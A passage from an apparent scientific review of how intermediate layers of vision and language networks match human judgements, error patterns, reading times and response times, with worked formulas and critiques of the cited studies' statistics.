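| DarkNet-53, convolutional layer 50 of 53 | 0.648 | 0.658 | 0.400 |

The fully connected layer had the best average rank across the three kinds of rating, but for each kind, a convolutional layer came first. No layer that topped a ranking was the last in its network.

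Günther and colleagues ranked hundreds of layers on the same data that they report, so small leads are weak evidence that one layer is better than another. The standard error of a correlation is roughly $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.007 for the photograph ratings, so GoogLeNet's lead of 0.033 over VGG-M-1024 on those ratings is unlikely to be due to chance. For typicality, with 7,500 ratings, the standard error is about 0.01, so DarkNet's lead of 0.011 could easily be due to chance.

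More accurate networks did not match the ratings better. GoogLeNet puts the right category first for 66.3% of ImageNet photographs, and the most accurate network tested does so for 79.6%. Günther and colleagues suspect that training causes this, because it penalises confusing two kinds of salamander as much as confusing a salamander with a toaster. This may favour small details over overall resemblance. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) fits this explanation. Its researchers chose each network's best layer using separate data.

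### Why the results differ

The first two studies both tested the same 19-layer VGG design, so the choice of network can't explain why their results conflict. The network's late layers matched people's judgements less well than its intermediate layers in the animal experiment, but matched them best in the experiment with rotated objects.

The tasks may explain part of it. Fur or eyes may be enough to tell that a photograph shows an animal, and a network may detect these in its intermediate layers. Kheradpisheh and colleagues found that recognising a motorcycle from any angle takes more layers.

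The best-matching layer also depends on how agreement is measured. Eberhardt and colleagues compared how difficult individual pictures were. The dissimilarities in the other study mostly reflect categories, because participants usually chose the right one and so responded in nearly the same way to two cars but very differently to a car and a ship. A late layer that separates cars from ships will match this pattern even if the cars that are difficult to classify from that layer aren't the ones people find difficult. Similarity ratings also depend on differences within a category, which a network has less need to preserve in its last layer. This could be why layers shortly before the last one matched those ratings best.

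The results also depend on the readout. A fitted classifier can give more weight to the useful entries of a hidden state, while the cosine uses them all as they are. A layer could therefore contain the information needed to match the ratings and still score badly with the cosine. To separate these explanations, researchers could apply all the measures to the same pictures and layers.

### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

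Two observers who are usually right will agree on most pictures by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from research on how far human raters agree. They call the result error consistency. If the observers' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

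and if $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 pictures and a network on 90. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of them. If both are right on 76 pictures and both wrong on six, they agree on 82%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.31.$$

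A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the two always succeed and fail together.

A difference in accuracy limits how high $\kappa$ can go. Even if all ten of the network's errors were among the person's 20, the two would agree on 90 pictures and $\kappa$ would be 0.62. If the network were right on 99 pictures, the maximum would be only 0.08. A very accurate layer therefore can't have high error consistency with people who make many mistakes. The rank correlation in the animal experiment doesn't have this limit, because a layer that gets every picture right can still have lower confidence on the ones people find difficult.

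Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 standard networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, among other kinds. On these pictures, the average error consistency was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, which Kubilius and colleagues designed to resemble the visual system, did no better, at 0.066. Its error consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so the two networks made largely the same mistakes.

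According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), differences in accuracy explain at least part of these low values. High values would not show that two systems work the same way, because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, two sorting programs can work in different ways and always give the same output.

### Blur and distortion

Newer networks match people's judgements more closely, and blurring the images improves the match further. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a large transformer trained on pictures and captions, using a benchmark of distorted images that people had seen for 200 milliseconds. Blurring the network's input raised its error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Its accuracy fell from 78%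 to 72%, the same as the human average.

The researchers chose the amount of blur that worked best on this benchmark, which could have exaggerated the gain. But a filter based on earlier measurements of human contrast sensitivity gave almost the same result, 0.365. They conclude that blur imitates how the eye and early visual processing filter a briefly shown picture. Matching human accuracy may also have helped. Wolff and colleagues calculated that error consistency on the benchmark can reach at most 0.674, at 67% accuracy, and that this limit approaches zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

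This suggests another explanation for the animal experiment. Wolff and colleagues kept the network's weights and the layer they read the same, so a poor match at the last layer can come from the input. The late layers of VGG16 may have used fine details that people could not make out in 50 milliseconds. Repeating the animal experiment with blurred pictures would show whether the best match moves to a later layer.

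How closely a network appears to match people also depends on how difficult the images are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with people on the same benchmark, grouping the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. It combined error consistency with a measure of whether people and models gave the same wrong answer. Convolutional networks were more like people than vision transformers were under moderate distortion, but less like people under severe distortion, a reversal that an average over all distortions would have hidden. Models trained on both images and text did well in both groups, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

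Those results concern the networks' final answers. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) gives some evidence about earlier layers. The researchers trained the early layers of a network with a separate objective, froze them, and trained a classifier on top. The most human-like version used a layer meant to correspond to V2, the second visual area of the cortex. It was much less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs than a network trained entirely on category labels, but it had higher error consistency with people than any comparison network of the same design. Because the early layers had a different training objective, the result doesn't show that the early layers of an ordinary classifier would match people as well.

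### Does agreement show a shared mechanism?

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that even perfect agreement between networks and people would not show that they recognise objects in the same way. Similarly, a digital clock can predict the time on a mechanical one although the two work differently.

They also describe an experiment in which a network learned to classify photographs by small patches of pixels added by the experimenters. For some placements of the patches, the network's dissimilarities matched recordings from a monkey's visual cortex as well as those of a normally trained network did. A good match can therefore come from a feature that no person or monkey would use. Kheradpisheh and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between layers and people.

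Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one property of the pictures at a time and compare the effects on people and networks. For example, when a picture has the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, people usually answer "cat", while many networks answer "elephant". Such an experiment identifies the feature behind the answers, unlike an average score over mixed photographs.

Some critics accepted much of the diagnosis. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms*, agree that networks often rival human accuracy by using different strategies, and add that the problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. They propose changing how networks learn. Serre also worked on the animal experiment. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for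 psychology, useful for studying both the broad organisation of human cognition and individual effects.

Other commentators objected that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model. The original article does discuss rival models, such as a 1987 theory of object recognition that explains many experimental results. But that theory can't take photographs as input, so it can't be tested on the same benchmarks. In a response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues say that the two sides still disagree about what models are for and how to evaluate their similarity to people.

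*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post on their more recent work, argues that showing one model predicts human data better than another is very weak evidence that the better model works like a person, because it might have predicted better even if it didn't work that way. The same objection applies to finding that layer 10 predicts people's choices better than layer 16. A stronger test would start from a specific prediction, such as that camouflage should reduce accuracy by similar amounts for people and for the classifier at layer 10, but by much less for the classifier at layer 16. Researchers could check this with photographs of the same animals against matching and contrasting backgrounds.

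## Do intermediate layers predict how people read?

Surprisal from an intermediate layer often fits people's reading times better than surprisal from the final layer, although the advantage is very small on held-out texts. The finding attracted attention because final-layer surprisal had led to the odd conclusion that better language models are worse models of human readers.

### Surprisal theory and the model-size puzzle

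According to surprisal theory, which goes back to work by John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008, readers constantly predict what comes next, and a word takes longer to process the less they expected it. In the theory's usual form, the extra time is proportional to the word's surprisal. For example, if each bit of surprisal adds 4 milliseconds, a word with a probability of 1/4 (2 bits) adds 8 milliseconds, and a word with a probability of 1/32 (5 bits) adds 20.

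Researchers can't observe a reader's probabilities, so they use a language model's instead. This works fairly well. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) cites earlier studies in which surprisal predicted held-out reading times in eleven languages and reading time rose linearly with surprisal across six English datasets.

Among the small language models of the 2010s, those that predicted text better generally matched readers better too. Larger transformers reversed the trend. Surprisal from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, fitted reading times better than surprisal from models many times its size. Riccio and Maturo found the same pattern in newer data. Within a family of models, the benefit of adding final-layer surprisal shrank with model size in 18 of 24 comparisons. Yet larger models were often better than smaller ones at predicting brain responses such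 as the N400.

A common explanation is that large models predict rare words too well. A large model that has seen an unusual surname in many documents may give it a low surprisal, which implies fast reading, while a person who has never seen the name slows down. Kuribayashi and colleagues suspected that the choice of layer also contributed, since earlier studies of reading times had taken surprisal only from the last layer.

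### Measuring the gain from surprisal

The published version of their study covers 30 models, up from 21 in a preliminary version. The models come from five families and have 14 million to 72 billion parameters and 6 to 80 layers. They read every layer with the logit lens, and also with the tuned lens for the 14 models that had one available. The human data came from 17 combinations of a text and a measure such as gaze duration, the time from first looking at a word until the eyes leave it.

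For each layer, they fitted two linear regressions to the average human response to each word. The reduced regression contained the length and frequency of the word and of the two words before it, along with the surprisals of those two earlier words. They included the earlier words because difficulty often spills over, so that a reader slows down one or two words late. The full regression added the surprisal of the current word at layer $\ell$:

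$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot b_t + \gamma\, s_\ell(w_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the response to word $t$, $b_t$ the list of baseline features, and $\varepsilon_t$ the error. The measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a regression gives to the observed responses. The gain from surprisal is the difference in log-likelihood between the two regressions, divided by the number of words $n$. For ordinary regressions with normally distributed errors, this equals

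$$\frac{\Delta LL}{n} = \frac12 \ln \frac{V_{\text{reduced}}}{V_{\text{full}}},$$

where $V$ is the variance that a regression leaves unexplained. If adding surprisal lowers it from 100 to 98, the gain is $\frac12\ln(100/98) = 0.0101$. The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms, so this is a gain of about 10 millinats per word. As a rule of thumb, each 10 millinats means that surprisal explained 2% of the variance left over by the baseline.

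### The same stories, read in two ways

The Natural Stories corpus gives the clearest contrast between measures, because researchers collected both self-paced reading times and Maze times for the same ten stories.

The table gives the average gain, in millinats per word, for the shallowest and deepest fifths of the layers. It also includes sentences from novels (the UCL corpus) and a set of filler sentences from a psycholinguistic experiment.

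| Text and measure | Logit lens, shallowest fifth | Logit lens, deepest fifth | Tuned lens, shallowest fifth | Tuned lens, deepest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced | 9.85 | 2.67 | 8.93 | 2.33 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.18 | 23.77 | 9.70 | 39.63 |
| UCL, self-paced | 22.88 | 4.77 | 15.78 | 1.27 |
| UCL, gaze duration | 22.11 | 6.53 | 16.28 | 5.57 |
| UCL, N400 | 56.86 | 22.58 | 11.31 | 37.11 |
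| Fillers, gaze duration | 6.66 | 10.36 | 8.94 | 14.00 |
| Fillers, Maze | 5.39 | 60.89 | 9.96 | 88.64 |

On Natural Stories, logit-lens surprisal from the shallowest layers explained about 2% of the remaining variance in self-paced reading times, and surprisal from the deepest layers explained about 0.5%. For the Maze task, the shares were 0.2% and 4.6%. The text was the same, so the difference must come from the task or the participants. The task is the more likely reason, because participants in self-paced reading can press a button before fully working out how a word fits, while those in the Maze task have to use the context to choose between two continuations.

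In the preliminary version, Kuribayashi and colleagues reported much larger gains for self-paced reading of these stories, 23.6 in the shallowest layers and 7.1 in the deepest. The corresponding gains for the Maze task were 1.6 and 31.8. The published study uses a corrected release of the self-paced data, which fixes a misalignment. The correction seems to account for much of the drop, because the tuned-lens gain for self-paced reading in the shallowest layers fell from 16.88 to 8.93 with the same 14 models, while the tuned-lens figures for the Maze task did not change. In both versions, gains were larger in the shallowest layers for self-paced reading and in the deepest layers for the Maze task.

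Kuribayashi and colleagues propose a more general pattern, in which earlier layers match fast responses and later layers match slower ones. For example, gaze durations are about 200 milliseconds long, while the N400 peaks at about 400 milliseconds. In a regression on more than 15,000 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the gain rose more steeply with depth for the N400 and the Maze task than for gaze duration ($p < 0.001$).

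That $p$-value is too small if the regression treated these combinations as independent, since they all come from 17 sets of human data and neighbouring layers give similar surprisals. The pattern also did not hold for gaze durations on the filler sentences, which the deepest layers fitted best, or for some other measures the researchers explored, such as the time readers spend on a word when they return to it.

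The ZuCo corpus should provide the fairest test, because it contains gaze durations and N400 responses recorded from the same people at the same time. But its N400 gains were at most 0.18 millinats with the logit lens. Even a meaningless predictor raises the total log-likelihood by about half a nat on average when researchers measure fit on the data they used for fitting. That is about 0.08 millinats per word over the roughly 6,600 words that Riccio and Maturo count in the normal-reading part of the corpus. The N400 results from ZuCo are therefore hard to distinguish from chance, so they provide little evidence about which layers match best.

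### When the two lenses disagree

For the N400 in the UCL corpus, the two lenses give opposite results. The logit lens gave its largest gain in the shallowest fifth of the layers, and the gain then fell to 16.07 before recovering slightly at the end. The tuned lens gave its largest gain in the deepest fifth. The two averages cover different sets of models, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large reversal on its own, because the lenses gave similar results for the other two measures on the UCL sentences.

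The shallow logit-lens values may measure similarity between words rather than predict the next word in any useful sense. GPT-2 and OPT use the same table for embedding and unembedding, and Riccio and Maturo note that the readout from the embedding gives the next word a surprisal of tens of nats. At that point the hidden state still mostly represents the current word, so the lens largely measures how similar the next word's vector is to the current word's. The N400 is smaller when a word is related in meaning to the one before it. A similarity score could therefore fit the N400 well even if shallow layers don't predict words as people do.

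Another analysis in the preliminary version fits this explanation. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used only words at the end of a sentence or clause, the logit-lens gain for the same N400 data rose with depth, from 3.77 in the shallowest fifth of layers to 16.31 in the deepest, and the tuned-lens gain also rose. The most context has built up by the end of a sentence, so similarity to the previous word may matter less there. The results were less consistent for self-paced reading of Natural Stories, where the logit-lens gain on these final words still fell with depth but the tuned-lens gain rose.

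### Does the model-size puzzle disappear?

When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models generally fitted the human data at least as well as smaller ones. The preliminary version of the paper reports an exception for the Maze task on Natural Stories, where smaller models still fitted better.

Larger models have more layers, so their best layer is more likely to score well by chance. But in several of these models, most of the inner layers scored well. For gaze durations in the Dundee corpus of newspaper articles, between 73% and 82% of the inner layers of GPT-2 XL and the larger OPT models beat the best final-layer score of any model in the same family. Results for Pythia varied more, from none of the layers in the 1-billion-parameter model to 73% in the two largest.

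The result was also weaker outside English. Kuribayashi and colleagues used five sizes of a multilingual model to predict gaze durations in 13 languages. An earlier layer predicted them better than the last layer in 55 of 66 settings, but the best layers were deeper than in the English experiments, and larger models still did worse in several languages. They suspect that the model's middle layers are biased towards English, as Wendler and colleagues had found in Llama 2.

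Two findings may help explain why shallow layers match readers better than the last layer does. The improvement was greatest for long and infrequent words, the kind that large models predict too confidently. Shallow layers also rely less on context. Their surprisals correlated more strongly with those of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone, while deep layers came closer to the surprisals of the best large model. Kuribayashi and colleagues link this to human working memory, which limits how much context a reader can use at once.

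Shallow-layer surprisal may do well partly because it supplies information missing from the baseline, which included each word's frequency but not its probability given the previous word. A bigram model could have supplied this information without a large network. Adding bigram surprisal to the baseline, as Riccio and Maturo later did in their own study, would show how much of the shallow layers' advantage remains.

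### Sentences that mislead the reader

Most of these datasets consist of ordinary prose, in which grammar seldom makes a word hard to read. Garden-path sentences are designed to be hard to parse. In "When the dog scratched the vet removed the muzzle", the reader first takes "the vet" as the one being scratched and has to reanalyse the sentence at "removed". Critics of surprisal theory have found that language models' surprisals do not account for how much people slow down in such sentences.

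Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 in *Dual Alignment between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*. Hayakawa and Saggion summarise the paper as showing that shallower layers better capture natural reading, while deeper layers better capture the difficulty of challenging syntax. Riccio and Maturo add that combining surprisal with the change in a word's probabilities between the first and last layers fit self-paced reading of garden-path sentences better than surprisal alone.

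Self-paced reading matched shallow layers for natural stories but not for difficult constructions, so the best layer depends on more than the speed of the human measure. A simpler explanation would be that deep layers match best whenever a response depends on the wider context, either because the task requires it, as in the Maze, or because the sentence does.

### Predicting reading times from whole hidden states

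Surprisal reduces a hidden state to one number. Researchers could instead fit a regression on all the numbers in the state, as they often do with brain recordings. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Probing for Reading Times* with mGPT, a multilingual model with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers per hidden state. They fitted linear regressions to eye-tracking data, penalizing large weights where this helped, and tested them by ten-fold cross-validation.

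The table shows how much each predictor reduced the mean squared error for English, compared with a baseline of standard factors. The units are squared milliseconds, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Total reading time includes any later returns to the word.

| Corpus and measure | Final-layer surprisal | Best hidden state (layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Provo, first fixation | 2.3 | 17.9 (2) |
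| Provo, gaze duration | 40.0 | 57.2 (2) |
| Provo, total reading time | 290.6 | 198.1 (2) |
| MECO, first fixation | 11.1 | 27.7 (2) |
| MECO, gaze duration | 51.0 | 139.9 (5) |
| MECO, total reading time | 605.1 | 914.9 (3) |

Shallow hidden states predicted both early measures better than surprisal did in both corpora. For total reading time, the better predictor depended on the corpus, so the paper's conclusion that surprisal is better for later measures doesn't hold for every comparison. The results also varied widely between the ten parts of the data, and only two of the four early-measure results were significantly better than the baseline at the strict threshold used. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, final-layer surprisal predicted gaze duration better than hidden states did. In Turkish, even the best hidden state gave slightly worse predictions than the baseline.

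Tsipidi and colleagues report the layer with the lowest error on the test data, which favours hidden states over the single value from the final layer. A larger concern is that they lacked the resources to run a comparison with an untrained network. They did refit the regressions to shuffled reading times, and the regressions fitted to the real times did better, so the hidden states contain information related to reading. But a layer-2 hidden state also identifies the word itself quite well. A regression with 2,048 inputs might learn that people read certain words quickly, and it could learn this from an untrained network too. According to Riccio and Maturo, Lin and colleagues found in 2026 that untrained networks of the same size reproduced much of the fit of such vector predictors.

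Tsipidi and colleagues also turned hidden states into surprisals with the logit lens, and the last few layers usually did best, even for gaze duration. They point out that mGPT is fairly small and that Kuribayashi and colleagues had found later layers better in smaller models. A finding that shallow layers best predict gaze duration can therefore hold for a network's hidden states but not for its surprisals.

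### Readers with smaller vocabularies

Hayakawa and Saggion asked whether the best depth differs between readers. Their data came from people with 21 native languages reading 12 encyclopedic texts in English. They compared the top quarter on a vocabulary test (276 readers) with the bottom quarter (228 readers), using logit-lens surprisal from twelve models. To summarise a whole curve of gains, they calculated an average relative depth weighted by the gain $\Delta LL_k$ at each of $N$ layers:

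$$PD = \frac{\sum_k k\,\Delta LL_k}{N\sum_k \Delta LL_k}.$$

With four layers and gains of 3, 4, 2 and 1, this predictive depth is (3 + 8 + 6 + 4)/(4 × 10) = 0.525.

For gaze duration, predictive depth was greater for the low-vocabulary group in 10 of the 12 models, by an average of 0.024. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that readers who find words harder to recognise turn to the context sooner. For total reading time, the average difference was only 0.003. Predictive depth was greater for total reading time than for gaze duration in all 12 models for the high-vocabulary group and in 10 for the low-vocabulary group. This fits the idea that slower measures match deeper layers.

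The vocabulary effect is small, about two layers in an 80-layer model, and much of it comes from two Gemma models. Without them, the average falls to about 0.01. All twelve models were compared with the same two groups of readers on the same texts, so they don't count as twelve replications. A new sample of readers would be a better test than more models.

Hayakawa and Saggion also tested whether the advantage of inner layers holds for new texts. They used 11 texts to choose a layer and fit the regression, then predicted average gaze durations on the twelfth, repeating this for every text. The chosen inner layer had a lower average error than the final layer in 21 of 24 cases across both groups and all models. This is good evidence that the advantage does not come only from choosing the layer after seeing the results.

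However, the average improvement was less than 0.1% of a word's gaze duration, or about 0.2 milliseconds for a 250-millisecond gaze. In the best case, Llama 3.1 70B with low-vocabulary readers, the typical error fell from about 9.3% to 9.1%. Even in that model, the choice of layer can matter little for a given word. "Improves" had a surprisal of 1.57 at the final layer and 8.87 at layer 46, but both regressions predicted a gaze of about 354 milliseconds, while the actual average was 279.

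### Resolution depth

All the studies so far choose a layer for a whole dataset. Riccio and Maturo instead asked at what depth the model works out each particular word, and whether this predicts reading time among words that end up equally surprising. They follow the surprisal of the word that actually occurred, from the embedding ($s_0$) to the last of $L$ layers ($s_L$). Each change between neighbouring readouts counts at the midpoint of its step, and the resolution depth is the average of these midpoints, weighted by the size of the change:

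$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i-\tfrac12}{L}.$$

Take a three-layer model and a word whose surprisals are 8, 3, 2 and 2. The changes are 5, 1 and 0, and the midpoints are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, so

$$D = \frac{\tfrac16\cdot 5 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac56\cdot 0}{6} = 0.22.$$

If another word has surprisals of 8, 8, 3 and 2, the changes are 0, 5 and 1, and $D$ is 0.56. Both words start at 8 and end at 2, but the second word's surprisal drops later in the network.

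Riccio and Maturo calculated $D$ with the tuned lens for ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, on eight English corpora with 81,957 usable words. The main measure for eye tracking was go-past time, the time from first looking at a word until the eyes move beyond it, including any looking back. Their controls were much stricter than those of the earlier studies. They included bigram surprisal, final-layer surprisal, the total change across layers, surprisal from the best single inner layer (chosen within the training data), and entropy, which is the average surprisal over the model's predictions for the word. They tested whether adding $D$ for the current and previous words improved predictions on held-out text.

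| Test | Gain (millinats per word) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| All corpora and models pooled | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| Pooled, with the order of the layers shuffled | −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Average across corpora | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Average across corpora, minus the gain from shuffled layers | 0.23 | 0.016 |
| Trained networks, logit lens | 0.22 | 0.025 |
| Untrained networks, logit lens | −0.03 | 0.75 |

The pooled result counts every word equally, so the largest corpora dominate it. The average across corpora treats the eight corpora as a sample of the texts one might study. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.56, so it is unclear whether adding $D$ would improve predictions for a new corpus.

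Part of the difference comes from error in estimating extra coefficients. On held-out data, two useless predictors lower the log-likelihood by roughly $1/n$ nats per word, where $n$ is the number of words in the corpus. This is negligible for the 33,624 words of GECO, a corpus of people reading a whole novel, but about 0.8 millinats for the 1,305 words of UCL eye tracking, where adding $D$ made predictions worse. Shuffling the layers keeps this error but removes the information about depth, and $D$ did better than its shuffled version in seven of the eight corpora. It therefore seems to carry some information about reading, but too little to be worth including when the corpus is small.

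The effect also varies by corpus. GPT-2's gain falls almost to zero (0.02) without the OneStop corpus of newspaper articles, and Pythia's shrinks to 0.07 without Natural Stories. GECO, which supplies two fifths of the words, shows almost no effect. OPT is the only family that keeps a significant gain without either OneStop or Natural Stories. Riccio and Maturo describe their analyses as exploratory, so the result needs a test on new data with the method fixed in advance.

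The comparison with untrained networks is less informative than it looks. Tuned lenses exist only for trained models, so the researchers had to use the logit lens for both. With that lens, leaving out the step just after the embedding reduced the trained networks' gain from 0.22 to 0.01. The tuned-lens gain remained at 0.19 without that step, but there is no untrained result to compare it with. The tuned lens's developers have since described the published lenses as severely undertrained, and better ones could change the size of the effect.

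Even at face value, a gain of 0.26 millinats is tiny. It corresponds to about 0.05% of the unexplained variance. It is 2% of the gain from final-layer surprisal and 30% of the gain from entropy. In the most favourable case, GPT-2 on OneStop, raising $D$ by one standard deviation lengthened go-past time by 0.6% to 1.3%, or 2 to 4 milliseconds on a word that takes 300. Reading slowed slightly more on the following word.

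Prediction depth, the layer from which the model's top choice stays the same, did not help predict how people read (−0.004 millinats). It depends on the word the model prefers, which is often not the word on the page. A measure that uses every change in the surprisal of the word people read did help.

Among words with equal surprisal, late-resolved ones tend to be short and common. In the largest GPT-2, they were often words such as "and", "in" and "to", which begin a new phrase. Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations for why people spend longer on them. Readers' probabilities may differ from those at any single layer, in which case the path across layers gives a better estimate of how surprised readers were. Or these words may take more effort to work out, even when they are no more surprising in the end.

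Averaging a word's surprisal over all layers, which ignores their order, gave a gain of 0.14. Adding $D$ to this average brought only another 0.10 ($p = 0.067$). These results fit the explanation based on better probability estimates, but don't rule out a separate effect of effort. Riccio and Maturo propose separating the two with experiments that vary how much computation a word requires while holding its probability fixed.

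## Can depth in a network stand for the time a person takes to decide?

Depth in a network can stand for decision time to a limited extent. People tend to respond more slowly to inputs that a network works out at a later layer, but the correlations for single items are weak. They could arise simply because some questions are hard for both people and networks.

Since a transformer runs all its layers for every input, researchers who compare depth with response time have to assume that the layer at which an answer becomes readable reflects how much work the answer required. If $d_i$ is that layer for item $i$ and $T_i$ is the average human response time, the simplest version is

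$$T_i = a + b\,d_i + e_i,$$

where $a$ is the time people need for everything except deciding (such as moving a hand), $b$ is the extra time per layer, and $e_i$ is the error. With $a$ at 600 milliseconds and $b$ at 20, an answer readable from layer 10 should take people 800 milliseconds and one readable from layer 25 should take 1,100. Riccio and Maturo relied on a similar idea when they used resolution depth to predict reading times.

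### A tempting wrong answer

In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu and colleagues tested the idea on 18 language models and two vision transformers. They drew on psychological theories in which a quick, intuitive answer comes first and slower reasoning may then correct it. Many of their items had a wrong answer that people find tempting.

| Domain | Items | Example of a tempting wrong answer | Human data |
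|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | 62 | Chicago, for the capital of Illinois | 56 people typed the answer |
| Capitals, recognition | The same 62 | The same | 41 people chose between two cities |
| Animals | 19 | Fish, for a whale | 108 people moved a mouse to a category |
| Gender and jobs | 40 | "Man", for a carpenter who is a grandmother | None |
| Syllogisms | 192 | "Invalid", for a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | Judgements from an earlier study |
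| Objects | 17 sets of altered pictures | None | Choices among 16 categories |

At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the right answer with the wrong one:

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{right}) - \log p_\ell(\text{wrong}).$$

In the Illinois example used earlier to explain the logit lens, subtracting the logit for "Chicago" from the logit for "Springfield" gives log-odds $\Delta_\ell$ of −1, 0.5 and 2 at the three layers.

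The first of their two main measures is the size of the model's change of mind. Let $m$ be the lowest log-odds at any layer. If $m$ is zero or more, the model never preferred the wrong answer and the measure is 0. Otherwise,

$$\text{change of mind} = \min(0, \Delta_L) - m.$$

Here $m$ is −1 and the final log-odds are 2, so the change of mind is 0 − (−1) = 1. The second measure, time to decision, is the layer from which the model consistently prefers the right answer:

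$$\text{time to decision} = \min\{\ell : \Delta_k \ge 0 \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}.$$

In the example, this is layer 2. The May 2025 version of the paper prints this formula with a maximum instead of a minimum. The maximum would give layer 3 here, and the last layer whenever the model ends up right. The paper's description in words fits only the minimum. Time to decision is prediction depth measured between two options, with the added condition that the final answer is right.

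Change of mind and time to decision can both mislead when the model's final answer is wrong. Log-odds of −3, −2 and −1 give a change of mind of 2, although the wrong answer is more likely throughout. Hu and colleagues set the time to decision to the last layer when the right answer never becomes more likely, so a high average can mean late decisions or more mistakes.

Both measures were generally higher for items with a tempting wrong answer, except for changes of mind in the gender and syllogism tasks. For capitals, Hu and colleagues collected human responses only for the 42 items with a tempting alternative, so this result compares the models with an expectation about people. The capitals result may also have a simpler explanation, because a model whose early layers favoured common names would show the same pattern. "Chicago" is probably a more common word than "Springfield", whereas for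 France, which is one of the items without a tempting alternative, the more common name is the right answer, "Paris".

The results also depended on model size. For the capitals with a tempting alternative, the smallest GPT-2 ranked the wrong city above the right one at every layer, while Llama-3.1 405B ranked the right one higher throughout. OLMo-2 13B switched from wrong to right partway through. Medium-sized models generally showed the largest shifts between answers, so if people do reach these answers in two stages, the most capable model isn't the best one to search for a similar process.

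### What the layers add to the final output

A hard question often leaves a model uncertain at the last layer as well, so a correlation between depth and response time could come from information that the output already contains. Hu and colleagues therefore began with a regression that predicted people's responses from four final-layer measures: the entropy of the model's predictions, the log probability of the right answer, the reciprocal of that answer's rank, and the log-odds. With every interaction between these measures included, the regression had 15 terms. They then added one measure of how the readouts changed across layers. To compare the two regressions, they calculated a Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the data's support for the larger one to their support for the smaller one, so a value of 1 favours neither.

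Many of the added measures gave Bayes factors above 1, including when the baseline measures came from the middle layer instead of the last, though many also explained almost none of the variation in the human data. Hu and colleagues don't consider this a problem, since they didn't expect every measure to predict every response. But 14 measures, up to 18 language models and 16 kinds of human response make up to about 4,000 combinations, and some would look successful by chance.

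The number of items is a more serious limitation. There were only 19 animals, and up to 15 baseline terms describing them. The regressions for animals and capitals let average speed vary by participant but not by item. If people are slow on "whale" for a reason unrelated to the model, the regression will count that slowness as 108 pieces of evidence, one for each participant. A chance match between a model's measure and a few slow items can therefore produce a large Bayes factor. Adding new animals would be a better test than adding participants.

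A measure can also succeed without involving timing. Several of the 14 add up a quantity, such as entropy, over all the layers. Such a sum may work because it estimates difficulty more steadily than one layer does, much as averaging surprisal over layers helped Riccio and Maturo predict reading times. Only time to decision and the measures that record the layer of greatest change or contribution test whether it matters when something happens in the network.

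Larger models explained more of the variation in accuracy and response times for recognising capitals and judging syllogisms, but less for categorising animals. The benefit of size levelled off for recalling capitals. In the vision transformers, the measures predicted accuracy better than response time, whereas a measure of processing time would ideally predict response time better.

### Finding the odd object

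*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports a much higher correlation. Participants saw three images, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and had to pick the odd one out. The objects included chairs, cars and abstract shapes. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials.

Bonnen and colleagues compared people with VGGT, a transformer trained on photographs taken from different places in the same scene. It learns to predict where the camera was, the distance to the point shown at each pixel, and its confidence in that distance. They gave it each pair of images from a trial. Confidence should be lower when two images show different objects, because their points don't correspond, so they took the image whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the model's choice. They didn't train the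 model on the task.

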